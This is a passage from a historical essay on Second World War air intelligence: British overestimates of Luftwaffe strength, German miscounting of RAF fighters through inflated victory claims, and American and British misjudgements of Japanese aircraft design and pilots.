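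An account on the website Weapons and Warfare instead describes the revision as a cut in the bomber force itself, from 2,500 to 1,250. Cox's wording could also mean this. Both readings give 1,250 sorties a day, but if the other 1,250 bombers existed and were under repair, they might be back in service within the following month.

Senior officers welcomed the lower figure, and some said they had never believed the old one. John Slessor, the Air Ministry's director of plans, wrote that he had always felt "we were loading the scales unduly against ourselves". The inter-service planning committee had made the same criticism, and Sholto Douglas, the deputy chief of the Air Staff, had said at the time that the estimate was too high. Some in the RAF had therefore objected to the worst-case assumptions before Lindemann challenged them, but they had lacked evidence for a better number.

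### What Enigma added

That evidence came from Enigma, the cipher machine that German forces used for their most secret radio messages. On 22 May 1940 codebreakers at Bletchley Park broke the cipher used for messages between Luftwaffe units and Göring's headquarters. By the end of June their decrypts, which the director of intelligence called "heaven-sent", showed that more German bombers were becoming fit to fly and that dive-bombers were arriving at airfields across the Channel.

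Officers still had to interpret the decrypts. One revealed that most German air units would not finish refitting before 15 July. The Joint Intelligence Committee's *Imminence of a German Invasion of Great Britain* (1940), a paper of 4 July, gave this item the highest grade for reliability and used it to argue that a full-scale invasion was unlikely before the middle of the month, though large raids could come at any moment. Hitler had ordered his forces to prepare invasion plans only two days before the paper. In an introduction to it, Cox suggests that the committee had underestimated Germany before the invasion of Norway in April and now tended to overestimate it. The decrypts helped Elmhirst to lower his estimate of German bombing, but even with them his colleagues exaggerated how soon Germany could invade.

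Enigma did not provide a complete count of the Luftwaffe either. Beale (2022), in *Comforts for the troops*, describes a summary of German strength returns that Bletchley Park compiled on 31 July. The codebreakers were reading some units' figures daily and others' only occasionally, and they had none for many units. Beale thinks the sample may still have been large enough to estimate typical serviceability, the supply of trained crews and the rate at which depleted units were recovering. On 6 August Bletchley Park produced an order of battle, meant for checking against other sources. It assigned some units to the wrong headquarters and missed the transfer of the fighters to separate commands.

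Returns like these could correct an estimate of serviceability more easily than an estimate of unit size. Many Staffeln had come back from France short of aircraft. If one reported nine, an officer who believed a full Staffel had 12 could reasonably assume it was waiting for three replacements. This may help explain why the figure of 12 lasted until 1941.

### Twelve aircraft or nine

By the winter, the argument over German air strength had been referred to a judge, Sir John Singleton. On 3 January 1941 he sent Churchill a confidential report on how to estimate the size of the German air force and compare it with the RAF. The Churchill Archives Centre (1941) describes an appendix giving "identified" and "estimated" figures for the German first-line establishment in 1939. The distinction was useful because identifying a unit, for instance by its call sign, did not reveal its size.

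Lindemann (1941) sent Churchill comments on the judge's interim report the next day. On 20 January he drafted a minute to the air secretary on the importance of accurate figures for the RAF as well. The British had not been counting the two air forces in the same way. The HyperWar Foundation notes that the RAF's first-line total left out an immediate reserve of four or five aircraft in each squadron. If three of a Staffel's 12 aircraft were also reserves, the comparison included Germany's reserves but not Britain's.

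In April 1941 air intelligence lowered its assumption from 12 aircraft per Staffel to nine. One set of figures, whose official origin is unclear, shows the effect of the earlier assumption. It gives a British estimate of 5,405 aircraft for June 1940, compared with 4,070 in German records. The ratio between them is 1.33, the same as 12 to nine.

| | British estimate | German records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
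| June 1940, at 12 per Staffel | 5,405 | 4,070 | 1.33 |
| June 1940, recalculated at nine | 4,054 | 4,070 | 1.00 |
| June 1941, at nine per Staffel | 4,540 | 4,322 | 1.05 |
| June 1941, if the British had kept 12 | 6,053 | 4,322 | 1.40 |

Better-documented figures give nearly the same result. The committee's total of 5,350 on 20 June is within about 1 per cent of 5,405. The HyperWar Foundation's table lists a German first line of 4,119 on 29 June, excluding transports, which is within about 1 per cent of 4,070. The committee's total is 1.30 times the table's. Unit size could therefore explain nearly all of the error in the overall count.

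The corrected total could match even if some of the figures behind it were wrong. Reducing the committee's 2,600 bombers and bomber-reconnaissance aircraft by a quarter leaves 1,950, but the forces assembled against Britain that July had only 1,410 long-range bombers and long-range reconnaissance aircraft. Unless Germany kept several hundred more elsewhere, the British were also overestimating the number of German bomber units. In that case, they must have undercounted something else for the corrected total to be correct.

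The Air Staff had already counted nine aircraft per Staffel in the mid-1930s, treating the other three of the 12 as reserves, but by June 1940 air intelligence was counting all 12 again. German records of the aircraft that units held agree with the figure of nine, which suggests that units lacked many of the reserves.

The peacetime strength of a Staffel (squadron), nine aircraft, was public knowledge by February 1941, when a newspaper article, *The Luftwaffe*, reprinted a Sunday Times survey that included the figure. The survey nevertheless estimated that Germany had about 9,000 aircraft available for full operations at any one time, almost twice the first-line strength shown in German records that March.

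The correction also made the RAF appear less outnumbered. The June estimate implies a German lead of about 1.9 to one over the RAF's August 1940 establishment of 2,913 aircraft. At nine aircraft per Staffel, the lead falls to 1.4 to one. Lindemann was still not satisfied in June 1941, when he sent Churchill a summary of the comparative figures that the Air Ministry now accepted and attached a list of points he considered "doubtful".

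### Why German strength could be 4,000 or 2,000

The recorded figure of 4,070 is about twice Cox's 2,000. The larger figure is so close to the official return for 29 June that it must cover the whole German first line except transports, and much of that force was not facing Britain.

In *The Rise and Fall of the German Air Force*, March, Lee and Barraclough (1948) count 2,600 aircraft in the two German air fleets in France and the Low Countries, including 1,200 long-range bombers, and a further 190 in Norway available for attacks on Britain. All three writers had worked in British air intelligence. Asher Lee had been chiefly responsible for intelligence on the Luftwaffe's order of battle from early 1940, and he returned to the subject with captured documents.

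| What the figure covers | Aircraft | June estimate of 5,000 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Whole first line with transports, 29 June | 4,476 | 1.1 |
| Whole first line without transports, 29 June | 4,119 | 1.2 |
| Forces for attacking Britain, including Norway, July | 2,790 | 1.8 |
| The two main air fleets, July | 2,600 | 1.9 |
| Cox's figure | About 2,000 | 2.5 |

Cox does not define the 2,000, but it probably refers to aircraft that were fit to fly against Britain. In August about 78 per cent of the bombers, fighters and long-range reconnaissance aircraft facing Britain were serviceable, and the same share of the 2,600 aircraft in the two main fleets would be 2,027. If serviceability in June was as low as Elmhirst later assumed for the bombers, half of the whole first line would have been fit to fly, which also comes to about 2,000. On either explanation, Cox is comparing an estimate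 of all Germany's first-line aircraft with a count of only those fit to fly. When the same categories are compared, the British estimates were about a fifth to a third too high.

The narrower count was more useful to the people planning Britain's defence, though, because it excluded aircraft that were under repair in Germany and could not immediately bomb London.

### Dowding and the bombers that never came

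Sir Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, the RAF's home defence force, would probably have fought the battle in much the same way with an accurate count. He believed in using as few fighters as he could and keeping the rest in reserve, and the exaggerated estimate of the Luftwaffe gave him another reason to do so. *'Dowding should go'* (Ray, 1992) shows that he held this view long before the June estimate. In September 1939 he was already complaining that he had the equivalent of 34 squadrons when the Air Staff thought home defence needed 52. He also resisted sending fighters to France.

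Cox found only one document that directly links an Enigma decrypt to a strategic decision by Dowding. In early September the decrypts showed about 160 bombers moving from Scandinavia to Belgium and France, and more dive-bombers arriving there. Keith Park, who commanded the fighters in south-east England, asked for two to six more squadrons. Dowding sent him two day-fighter squadrons, based well back from the coast, and took away a night-fighter squadron. He made most of his other changes that summer in response to his own losses.

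An underestimate might have been more dangerous, because it could have tempted Dowding to commit his reserves too early. But Cox thinks the overestimate could have had serious political consequences after the fall of France if Britain's government had been less determined.

The overestimate did lead air intelligence to misread German strategy. In August the staff believed that the Luftwaffe was holding back a large part of its long-range bomber force until it had won control of the air, when in fact the Germans had committed more or less everything by the middle of the month. The staff saw far fewer bombers than they expected, and they attributed the difference to a German plan rather than to an error in their own count. This mistake did little damage either, since it also encouraged Dowding to save his fighters for later.

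British figures for German losses had a similar problem. Between 8 August and 2 October the defences claimed to have destroyed 2,091 German aircraft, but the actual loss was about 1,300. Air intelligence could confirm only 837 of the claimed losses from wreckage and intercepted radio messages. The staff noted the gap of 1,254 in a minute of 13 October but blamed it on the limits of their sources, without asking whether pilots and gunners were claiming too much.

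The inflated estimate of German reserves may have made those claims easier to believe. An air force with 7,000 spare aircraft could easily have lost more than 2,000 in eight weeks and kept attacking at full strength, whereas one with 1,000 could hardly have done so unless its factories were replacing the losses very quickly. Information on the scale of German losses might have contradicted the claims, but Enigma decrypts did not provide it.

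Fighter Command suffered for this in 1941, when it began sending fighters over occupied Europe. Claims were much harder to check because the wreckage fell on the German side of the Channel. The command went on accepting them and believed it was wearing the Luftwaffe down, while its own losses were severe.

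## German estimates of the Royal Air Force, 1939–1940

German officers came to believe that the RAF was running out of aircraft, while British officers were overestimating the Luftwaffe's numbers. In early September 1940 German air intelligence thought Fighter Command had only 150 to 300 fighters left, according to the historian Horst Boog (in Probert and Cox, *The Battle Re-Thought*, 1991). By about November the Luftwaffe's operations staff had realised that they had underestimated British fighter strength by 100 per cent, presumably meaning that the real force was twice as large as they had thought.

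In July 1940, at the start of the Battle of Britain, the Germans overestimated the number of British fighters by about 30 per cent. Their estimate became too low during the fighting, mainly because of how the staff updated it.

### Study Blue

Joseph Schmid headed the 5th Abteilung, the intelligence department of the Luftwaffe's General Staff, from 1938. Between January and June 1939 he directed a study of British air power and the British economy that Göring had ordered, code-named Study Blue. Göring gave permanent seats in the study group to Milch, to Ernst Udet, who ran aircraft procurement, and to Hans Jeschonnek, the chief of the General Staff. Civilian experts on industry, trade and technology joined them at meetings once or twice a week, according to *Luftwaffe Air Intelligence During the Battle of Britain*.

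In its 94-page report, the group rated the Luftwaffe above any other single European air force in numbers, equipment, training and command. It called Britain very vulnerable to air attack, especially because of the country's dependence on imports. But German bombers would have had to fly without fighter cover, and could not have reached most of the critical targets if they had to go round Belgium and the Netherlands.

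On 2 May 1939, while the study was under way, Schmid reported that Britain and France could not catch up with German air expansion in the next one or two years. Cox points out that within a year British aircraft production was 50 per cent higher than Germany's. Schmid also thought Britain could defend only the area around London. Cox presumes that Schmid did not know about British radar and imagined the RAF using up its fighters on standing patrols.

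In May 1939 General Felmy concluded from exercises that his air fleet had too few bombers, that their range was too short and that crews were poorly trained in instrument flying. He had already warned in 1938 that he lacked the means for a war of destruction against Britain. A General Staff appraisal of 22 May used his findings and added that terror attacks on London would only strengthen the British will to resist. In July Schmid presented Study Blue to Göring, with Felmy in the audience, and Göring liked Schmid's optimism. Felmy set out the Luftwaffe's weaknesses again after war broke out, and Hitler had him removed from his command on a pretext.

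Felmy had tested the Luftwaffe rather than the RAF. Schmid's confidence in 1939 came at least as much from overrating German bombers as from underrating British defences.

### The appreciation of July 1940

On 16 July 1940 Schmid's department issued an assessment of the RAF. Like the British, the department multiplied the number of units by an assumed unit size. Fifty squadrons of 18 aircraft made 900 fighters, and the department assumed that 75 per cent of them, or 675, were serviceable.

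The estimated number of squadrons was almost exactly right. *The Battle of Britain: The Prelude*, another chapter of Collier's official history, gives 48 squadrons of single-engined fighters ready for action on 9 July, with four more forming or re-equipping. The assumed size of 18 aircraft per squadron was also close to the British establishment. A squadron's normal establishment was 16 aircraft, and after the fall of France the Air Staff added four more to each of 36 squadrons. If all 36 were among the 48 ready squadrons, the total establishment of those 48 was 912 aircraft. But squadrons usually fought with 12 aircraft each, so Dowding could not count on having more than about 600 fighters in action at once.

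| | German estimate, 16 July | British figure |
|---|---|---|
| Single-engined fighter squadrons | 50 | 48 ready, 4 forming or re-equipping |
| Fighters | 900 | About 690, from Cox's percentage |
| Serviceable fighters | 675 | 622 |
| Fighters built each month | 180–300, and likely to fall | 450–500, July to September |
| Fighter pilots | No shortage of men | 1,253, against an establishment of 1,450 |
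| Heavy anti-aircraft guns | 1,194 | 1,204 when France fell |
| Light anti-aircraft guns | 1,114 | 581 when France fell |

The worst numerical error about fighters was the estimate of production. The middle of the German range, 240 a month, was about half the true rate. Output had been accelerating since April, but the department expected it to fall as raw materials ran short and bombs hit factories. Schmid also did not know about the Civilian Repair Organization, which was returning large numbers of damaged aircraft to service.

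The appreciation missed the RAF's most serious weakness, its shortage of trained pilots. Fighter Command was 197 pilots short of its authorized strength in early July and still 181 short of a larger authorized strength at the end of August. The department also rated both the Hurricane and the Spitfire below the Messerschmitt 109, Germany's main single-engined fighter, although German pilots soon found the Spitfire equal to the 109.

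Other accounts attribute much lower estimates to Schmid. The Government of Canada's *Unrealistic expectations* (2020) says he reported 200 front-line fighters and about 500 bombers, against real totals of over 600 and 536. The July text instead credits the RAF with 900 fighters and 1,150 bombers. The figure of 200 fighters may be a confusion with monthly production, which Boog says Schmid put at 200. Boog writes that around the beginning of August Göring was relying on an estimate of 400 to 500 British fighters. Combat losses cannot explain the drop from 900, since Fighter Command lost only 77 aircraft in July, according to a table on the History Learning Site.

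### Radar and control

The July text did not mention radar. General Wolfgang Martini's signals intelligence service had known about the British stations before the war and had sent the airship Graf Zeppelin to search for their frequencies. Collier finds the appreciation "not too wide of the mark" in most respects but treats the neglect of radar as a bad miscalculation. Radar helped Dowding distinguish main attacks from diversions and send his fighters where he needed them, an advantage that a correct count of British aircraft would not have shown.

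The department also thought that the RAF's high command was inflexible and its squadrons were tied to their home bases. Martini's listeners then discovered that ground controllers were directing British fighters by radio. In early August Schmid told the air fleets that this tied the fighters to their stations, so a massed German attack would meet only light opposition. This looks like confirmation bias, because he took evidence of a flexible system as proof of a rigid one. In practice, controllers could move squadrons between sectors, and large German formations were easier to track than small ones.

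On 15 August 1940 the Luftwaffe sent some 150 to 160 aircraft across the North Sea, expecting to find northern Britain stripped of fighters. It lost 23 of them, about 15 per cent, and never repeated the operation, according to Group Captain Tom Gleave in the symposium proceedings edited by Probert and Cox.

German bombers attacked radar stations but soon stopped. Damaged stations kept transmitting even when they could no longer receive, and German officers concluded that the vital equipment was in bombproof bunkers. Most of it was actually in huts. Cox believes further attacks would have crippled the defences. Derek Wood, another speaker at the symposium, stressed that the stations were very hard to bomb and that mobile sets could fill gaps in the chain.

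### The running tally

During the battle Schmid's staff updated their estimate by simple arithmetic. They took the strength they had assumed at the start, subtracted the aircraft that German airmen claimed to have shot down, and added the fighters they thought British factories had built:

new estimate = old estimate − claimed victories + assumed production

German claims of British aircraft destroyed were far too high. On 20 August German intelligence reported that 644 British aircraft had been destroyed between 12 and 19 August, but the true number was 141. Cox lists claims for seven later days, up to 15 September, that total 444 aircraft, about three times the actual loss of 144.

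Collier's *The Battle of Britain: The Second Phase* puts British losses on 24, 26 and 28 August at 73 aircraft, slightly more than Cox's 63. The Luftwaffe lost 109 aircraft on those days and claimed to have destroyed 160 British ones. German commanders who believed the claims would have thought they were destroying about three aircraft for every two they lost, when by Collier's figures they were losing about three for every two they destroyed.

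A worked example shows how these errors build up. Fighter Command lost 290 aircraft between 19 August and 6 September, according to Boog, or about 107 a week. Factories were building about 109 fighters a week. If German airmen claimed 3.1 aircraft for each one they destroyed, the staff would subtract 330 a week and add only 55, the midpoint of their production estimate. Every column below starts from the German figure of 900, so the differences come only from the weekly errors.

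| Weeks of fighting | True losses and output | Only output wrong | Only losses wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 1 | 902 | 848 | 679 | 625 |
| 2 | 904 | 796 | 458 | 350 |
| 3 | 906 | 744 | 237 | 75 |

Underestimating production removes 54 fighters from the staff's tally each week, and overestimating losses removes another 223. After three weeks the tally would have been 831 fighters too low, because the method does not correct earlier errors. Accepting the pilots' claims causes about four-fifths of the error, and an accurate production figure would have delayed the tally's collapse by less than a week.

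The German overestimate of Fighter Command's starting strength offset these errors only briefly. The July text listed 900 aircraft, about 210 too many, but the tally falls by 275 a week, so the excess would disappear in five or six days.

The example simplifies the balance by leaving out repairs and aircraft in storage. Gleave says the fighter reserve was low but not yet dangerously low. Fighter Command lost 344 aircraft in August, by the History Learning Site's count, fewer than the factories were building in a month.

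If Schmid's staff had subtracted every claim from 900, the 644 claims for 12–19 August alone would have reduced the figure to about 320, even after adding a week's production, and later claims would have taken it below zero before 7 September. To arrive at 150 to 300, they must have discounted some claims, left out other types of aircraft or made some other adjustment. Even so, Cox writes that by German calculations Fighter Command should have been destroyed, and that its continued resistance perplexed the high command.

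### The attack on London

In early September the senior Luftwaffe commanders met at The Hague. Albert Kesselring, who led one of the two main air fleets, said that Fighter Command had been destroyed. Hugo Sperrle, who led the other, said it still had 1,000 aircraft. Luftwaffe signals intelligence also had better figures than Schmid's, but Kesselring's view prevailed.

On 7 September the Luftwaffe shifted its attacks from British airfields to London. Orders for that day's raid called for an initial attack to make British fighters take off, so that they would be running out of fuel when the main force arrived. This plan made more sense if the RAF had few fighters left.

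The low estimate was only one reason the Germans switched to attacking London. A German air corps had already proposed attacking the city to draw British fighters into battle, and Hitler was angry about RAF raids on Berlin. In *The Battle of Britain: The Last Phase*, Collier accepts that the Germans had some reason to think Fighter Command had suffered severely, but he thinks the obvious conclusion was to intensify the attacks on its control stations.

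Historians also disagree about how much the mistake harmed Germany. Cox argues that attacking London ensured the Luftwaffe's defeat in the daylight battle, because it relieved pressure on the airfields and took German fighters to the limit of their range. Boog thinks the relief was less decisive, since Fighter Command could have withdrawn to airfields that German single-engined fighters could not reach. On 16 September, the day before Hitler postponed the invasion, Göring still believed that four or five more days of heavy losses would finish Fighter Command.

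### Organisation and flattery

Cox traces nearly all the failings of German air intelligence to its organisation. Operations officers often wrote the intelligence assessments themselves, based them on what the Luftwaffe intended to do, and frequently did not consult the intelligence officer. Schmid also planned operations. The RAF's *Translations from Captured German Documents* lists his November 1939 proposal for the conduct of air warfare against Britain. An officer who helped design a campaign may be too ready to expect success. But Cox does not identify a figure that changed because intelligence was subordinate to operations, so this effect is an inference, and Felmy, an operational commander, gave the more sober judgement in May 1939.

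There is better evidence that rivalry between agencies did harm. Schmid's department controlled only two of some eight agencies that collected air intelligence, and ten agencies evaluated information on radar. He did not control prisoner interrogation either, whereas the British circulated about 40 copies of each interrogation report. Cox suggests that the July appreciation may have omitted radar because Martini's service had not told Schmid about it, or because Schmid's department lacked the technical knowledge to see why it mattered. Sharing information would not have been enough, because Schmid misread Martini's evidence on fighter control when he did receive it.

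Schmid also worked in Göring's ministerial office and had a reputation for making his reports more palatable to Göring. The July text rated the Messerschmitt 110, a twin-engined fighter, as inferior only to a skilfully flown Spitfire. Cox thinks this was "almost certainly" meant to please Göring, who was proud of his 110 units. That is plausible, but Udet praised the same aircraft in a separate comparison on 10 August, and Boog attributes such judgements partly to euphoria after Germany's early victories. A wish to flatter Göring also does not explain why Schmid overestimated the RAF's fighter numbers in July. Felmy's dismissal shows that reporting bad news could be dangerous, but it is not evidence that Schmid changed a particular number out of fear.

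British air intelligence was independent of the operations staff and had no superior like Göring to please, but it made the same mistake, so the inflated German claims do not need to be explained by such pressures. However, the British also overestimated German reserves, and in early September they still expected the Luftwaffe's fighter force to remain effective for another six weeks.

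## American and British estimates of Japanese aircraft and pilots

While British and German air intelligence mainly misjudged numbers of aircraft, American and British officers who studied Japan more often misjudged quality. In 1941 many of them still believed that Japanese designers could only copy foreign aircraft, which had been true in the 1920s but no longer was.

### A belief that had once been true

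In 1919 the Japanese navy had 32 aircraft, all foreign. Two years later a British mission of former RAF officers arrived to train its airmen. Pyke recounts that Britain agreed to help, assuming the Japanese could copy foreign equipment but not improve on it.

American officers also saw that Japan depended on foreign aircraft designs. In May 1925 the naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan had yet to design an aircraft or engine "of any value whatsoever". An American summary in June 1927 found that all Japanese military aircraft were of foreign design, though Japanese factories had built about half of them. It estimated that Japan was three years behind the leading powers in engines and airframes, and would need 20 years to compete with them if nothing changed.

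Japanese aircraft were easy to assess when they were copies of foreign designs. An officer who recognised a French or British type could look up its performance, or ask the foreign engineers who had helped Japan build it. But if an aircraft had no foreign original, an officer who matched it to a likely European model would misjudge its performance.

In the 1930s the Japanese army and navy began writing their own specifications and having manufacturers compete with prototypes. The losing firm then built the winner's design under licence and learned its techniques. A Soviet writer, D. Streshnevsky, noticed the change in 1934, pointing out that Japan had stopped importing aircraft in bulk in 1931 and engines in late 1932. He exaggerated Japan's progress, since the navy's dive bomber of that year was still a modified German Heinkel, but he was right that Japan was becoming less dependent on foreign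 aircraft. The American naval attaché's office forwarded a translation of his book in 1936.

British engineers who visited Japan in 1935 were less perceptive. A Mr Parker of the Bristol Company called the Japanese "notorious copyists" and blamed senior managers who would not trust their junior designers. His colleague Burgoine thought Japanese aircraft were based entirely on foreign designs.

American officers had fewer and fewer chances to check such opinions. In December 1935 they visited the naval air station at Tateyama, where their guide said the hangars were being enlarged for "much larger bombers" of a new type. This was the G3M, which entered service within months. (The Japanese navy used codes such as G3M, while army aircraft had Ki numbers.) On a visit a year later, the two officers escorting the Americans claimed to know almost nothing about aviation and tried to end the visit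 in 20 minutes. The Americans extended it to four hours but spent only about one hour inspecting anything.

### Copies of aircraft that did not exist

When the G3M, a twin-engined bomber, appeared over China in 1937, American observers immediately took it for a copy of the German Junkers 86. Pyke considers it a wholly Japanese design, superior to the Junkers in every way and better than any British or American bomber of the time except the B-17 prototype.

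In July 1939 the American naval attaché and both his assistants spent an hour inspecting a G3M at Haneda airport in Tokyo. They called it "a credit to Japanese manufacturing" but decided it was a copy of a Heinkel, with ailerons taken from Junkers. They did not realise that it could carry torpedoes as well as bombs. Pyke found no sign that the disagreement over which German firm had designed the aircraft led anyone to doubt that it was a German design.

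The Americans did better with the B5N, a single-engined carrier aircraft that could also drop torpedoes. That same month the assistant naval attaché for air happened to photograph three of them over Yokohama. He estimated their performance remarkably well, though he put their speed too low. Four months later he was allowed to look at one for an hour from 50 feet away. In 1940 the military attaché in Chungking, China's wartime capital, sent home accurate figures from Chinese tests of an improved B5N captured intact. Pyke rates it the world's best carrier attack aircraft until mid-1942. None of the attachés' reports mentioned that the design was Japanese, so they did not weaken the belief that Japan copied foreign aircraft.

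American officers even described nonexistent Japanese aircraft as copies of European designs. In August 1940 the naval attaché reported a new army dive bomber, the Type 99, with wings mounted halfway up the fuselage and a retractable undercarriage. He called it a copy of a French Dewoitine with German dive brakes. The report probably combined two real aircraft, the navy's D3A and the army's Ki-51. Both were called Type 99 because Japan's forces numbered types by the last digits of the year in the Japanese calendar. Neither had the wings or undercarriage he described.

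In November 1940 a source graded "reliable" described a Japanese fighter, supposedly the single-engine Zero, as having one engine pulling and another pushing. The attaché said the fighter was based on the Dutch Fokker D-23.

In both cases the attaché seems to have matched a description to the most similar European aircraft. Almost any description, however inaccurate, could be matched this way, so a match was not evidence of copying.

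The same belief distorted judgements of Japanese industry. A July 1937 report called Japan's factory expansion "relatively sound" but said it would fail without large imports of foreign staff, materials and ideas. An August 1939 assessment rated finished Japanese aircraft comparable in quality to American ones but said that no successful Japanese design was in military or commercial use, although the G3M and B5N were both in service.

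### The reports that were right

The best American report on Japanese aircraft design was based on the wreck of an A5M, the Japanese navy's carrier fighter, which Chinese specialists tested after it came down over Nanchang in February 1938. American officers learned that Japan had made the plane's airframe, engine, metal sheeting, propeller shafts and instruments. Some parts were built under foreign licence, but Japanese engineers had designed many of the others. The officers concluded that Japan could now build aircraft without foreign supplies. According to Pyke, no other American report drew this general conclusion from the details of a particular aircraft.

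In June 1939 another American officer judged Japanese aircraft roughly equal to those in service in the United States, France and Italy, and better than Soviet ones. Pyke considers this accurate, though the report gave few details because secrecy had made them hard to get. The Japanese press did not print an official photograph of the Ki-27, the army's main fighter, until it had been in service for two years.

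### The Zero

In October 1937 the Japanese navy asked for a successor to the A5M with twice the range of any other fighter. The result was the Type 0 carrier fighter, or Zero, which first fought in China in 1940.

In January 1941, the Japanese let the American assistant naval attaché sit in the cockpit of a Zero at an exhibition at Haneda, a rare security lapse. He reported its weight and engine power, the design of its landing gear, and the alloy used in its wings and fuselage. Some readers of his report accused him of understating the aircraft's weight and overstating its speed. In a case of mirror imaging, American engineers could not see why anyone would build such a light fighter, because they would not have built one themselves.

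Better evidence came from a Zero that Chinese forces shot down at Chengdu on 20 May 1941. They compiled a data sheet from its remains and from interviews with prisoners. Warbird Forum's *Sussing out the 'Chengdu Zero'* reproduces the sheet, which gives the normal loaded weight as 2,335 kilograms. A Zero that the Americans recovered in 1942 had a cockpit plate giving 2,365 kilograms, according to a wartime bulletin reprinted in Lone Sentry's *Mitsubishi-Nagoya Zero Fighter*. The Chinese figure was 1.3 per cent lower, and the Chinese estimate of top speed, 314 miles an hour, was within 4 per cent of the 326 that American testers later measured.

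The Chinese gave their drawings to Major James McHugh, the American naval attaché in Chungking, who sent them to the Navy Department. The drawings also reached Claire Chennault, who was training the American volunteer pilots known as the Flying Tigers to fight for China. Chennault used them to teach his pilots and passed them to the War Department, which ignored them.

The drawings were wrong only about the Zero's tail, which the crash had destroyed. The Chinese had drawn a rounded one like the Ki-27's. This made the Zero look more like the Ki-43, a newer army fighter, and probably helped persuade Chennault's pilots that the Ki-43s they later fought were Zeros.

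A captured Japanese bomber pilot told the Chinese that the Zero was meant to dive on an enemy, zoom upwards and dive again, not to fight long aerobatic battles. He was describing the Japanese navy's preferred tactics. Early Zero pilots had also complained that it was less agile than the A5M, an exceptionally agile aircraft. But American officers took the prisoner to mean that the Zero manoeuvred badly. In July 1941 Major Ronald Boone, drawing on Chinese reports and descriptions of the aircraft, wrote that it had a large turning circle and limited aerobatic ability. In fact, tight turning at low speed was one of its greatest strengths.

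### What light construction gained and cost

The Zero was light because Japan had difficulty making powerful engines. According to the Chinese data sheet, its engine could produce at most 925 horsepower. The designer, Jiro Horikoshi, left out pilot armour and self-sealing fuel tanks to get long range and a fast climb from that engine. The navy hoped the fighter would be too agile to be hit often.

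The Zero was light and had very large ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft, so it could turn tightly at low speeds. It could also pull up so sharply that it sometimes looped onto an attacker's tail. At high speeds the ailerons became very hard to move. According to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum's *How fast was the Zero?* (2012), they began to stiffen at about 186 miles an hour, and by 230 even a slow roll was difficult. The Zero was also slow in a dive. After testing a captured one, American intelligence advised pilots to fight it only at speeds above 300 miles an hour.

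The Zero was not especially fast in level flight. The museum puts its top speed at 317 to 332 miles an hour, compared with 331 for an early version of the US Navy's Wildcat and 355 for the US Army's P-40E.

Once the Zero had become famous, some writers exaggerated its speed. Time's wartime article *What Adds Up to a Zero* credited it with more than 350 miles an hour at 10,000 feet, but American testers measured 305 at that height. The article also called it a "hodgepodge" with an engine essentially copied from an American one.

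Combat therefore corrected the low opinion of the Zero's performance but did not end the belief that Japan only copied. Even after the war, the official history of the US Army Air Forces described Japanese aircraft as "hybrids of foreign designs" in its chapter *Air War, 1939-41*. This was partly true, because Japanese engineers had learned a great deal from foreign engines and components. But the origin of an aircraft's parts did not show how well it would fly. The officers who mistook the G3M for a German bomber could still have rated it highly if they had judged it by its performance.

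### Judgements of Japanese pilots

American observers had a fairly low opinion of Japanese pilots in the 1920s. In 1927 one observer found their flying timid and blamed this on too much time in the classroom and too little in the air. Another rated them "good" and American pilots "very good".

Foreign visitors in the mid-1930s judged Japanese pilots more favourably. Philip Lucas, a test pilot for the British firm Hawker, spent two and a half months in Japan in 1935 and found its pilots competent. Parker and Burgoine called them "excellent" but said they lacked initiative and originality, without explaining what they meant. Two air force officers, one German and one British, toured Japanese air stations early in 1935 and rated the pilots as good, though the British officer found their manoeuvring conservative.

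Two American visitors were harsher. R. Moffett, an engine specialist, said naval pilots were "very poor" at handling modern engines, and Victor Bertrandias of the Douglas Company saw the same fault in commercial pilots. The fault was probably real, since the two men described it separately. The complaint about originality was much vaguer and closely resembled what Parker and Burgoine believed about Japanese designers.

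The first months of the war with China, which began in July 1937, seemed to support the critics. Japanese bombers attacked Nanking and other cities without fighter escorts and suffered badly, so commanders stopped the raids until escorts arrived. Foreigners could fully observe the air fighting only at Shanghai, early in the war, so they saw Japanese airmen before those airmen had learned from their mistakes.

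Observers could also misread the improvements. In June 1939 the assistant naval attaché for air watched a fighter squadron take off at night from Yokosuka in formation. He called the formation "perfect" but "very open". Pyke infers that he thought the pilots could not fly closer together, though he may only have been describing what he saw. Japanese squadrons had deliberately loosened their formations to give each aircraft room to manoeuvre, as the other major air forces were doing.

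On 17 September 1940 the American naval attaché's office reported the views of Chinese pilots who had fought the Japanese. The pilots thought Japanese dive-bombing was very poor, but said that level bombing had "improved tremendously" and that the discipline of the navy's medium bombers was excellent. They especially praised the airmen from the aircraft carriers, and said the Japanese now escorted their bombers whenever they could. American officers could easily discount these views, because many Chinese pilots were badly trained.

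Ten days later, American army intelligence issued a handbook on Japan's air services. It said that a "national tendency" towards slow thinking and routine kept Japan from training pilots as good as Europe's best. It conceded that the war had made the air services more formidable, but gave this limited weight because the Chinese had offered so little opposition.

Popular writers went further. In a 1939 book, Fletcher Pratt called the Japanese "daring but incompetent aviators" and claimed that inner ear defects gave them a poor sense of balance, that they were generally short-sighted, and that they lacked the individuality needed for air combat. Pyke finds nothing this crude in the classified reports. The handbook also acknowledged that experience had improved Japanese pilots, which Pratt's theory hardly allowed for.

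Secret and public writing overlapped, though. The 1937 report on Japan's factories blamed a "natural inaptitude" for aviation, and Pyke himself finds some racial prejudice in the handbook. William Puleston, a former director of naval intelligence, also told the public in 1941 that American airmen had more natural aptitude than the Japanese.

According to *Air War, 1939-41*, Japan's front-line pilots in late 1941 had received about 300 hours in training units before joining a squadron, compared with 200 for American army cadets. The average first-line Japanese pilot had about 500 flying hours, and those in the carrier groups that would open the war had over 800. About half of Japan's army pilots had fought in China or against the Soviet Union, but only a tenth of the navy's land-based pilots had fought in China.

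American officers were more accurate about Japan's ability to replace pilots. In 1936 the military attaché in Tokyo, Lieutenant Colonel William Crane, warned that Japan's pilot reserves barely met peacetime needs. He expected heavy losses to force Japan to shorten training and send novices into combat, which it later did. In 1941 Japan trained about 3,000 pilots, while the US Army and Navy together trained 11,000.

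### British estimates in the Far East

The British once had inside knowledge of Japanese naval aviation. But during the 1930s they increasingly failed to notice Japan's progress in the air, according to a note in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* on the historian John Ferris's work.

Estimates of Japanese air strength mattered because Britain planned to defend Singapore, its main base in the region, mostly from the air. In July 1940 the Chiefs of Staff recommended 336 modern first-line aircraft for the Far East. In October a conference of local commanders asked for 566. When war began in December 1941 the RAF had 362 aircraft in the region, only 233 of them serviceable, according to *Japan Strikes*, a chapter of the RAF's official history.

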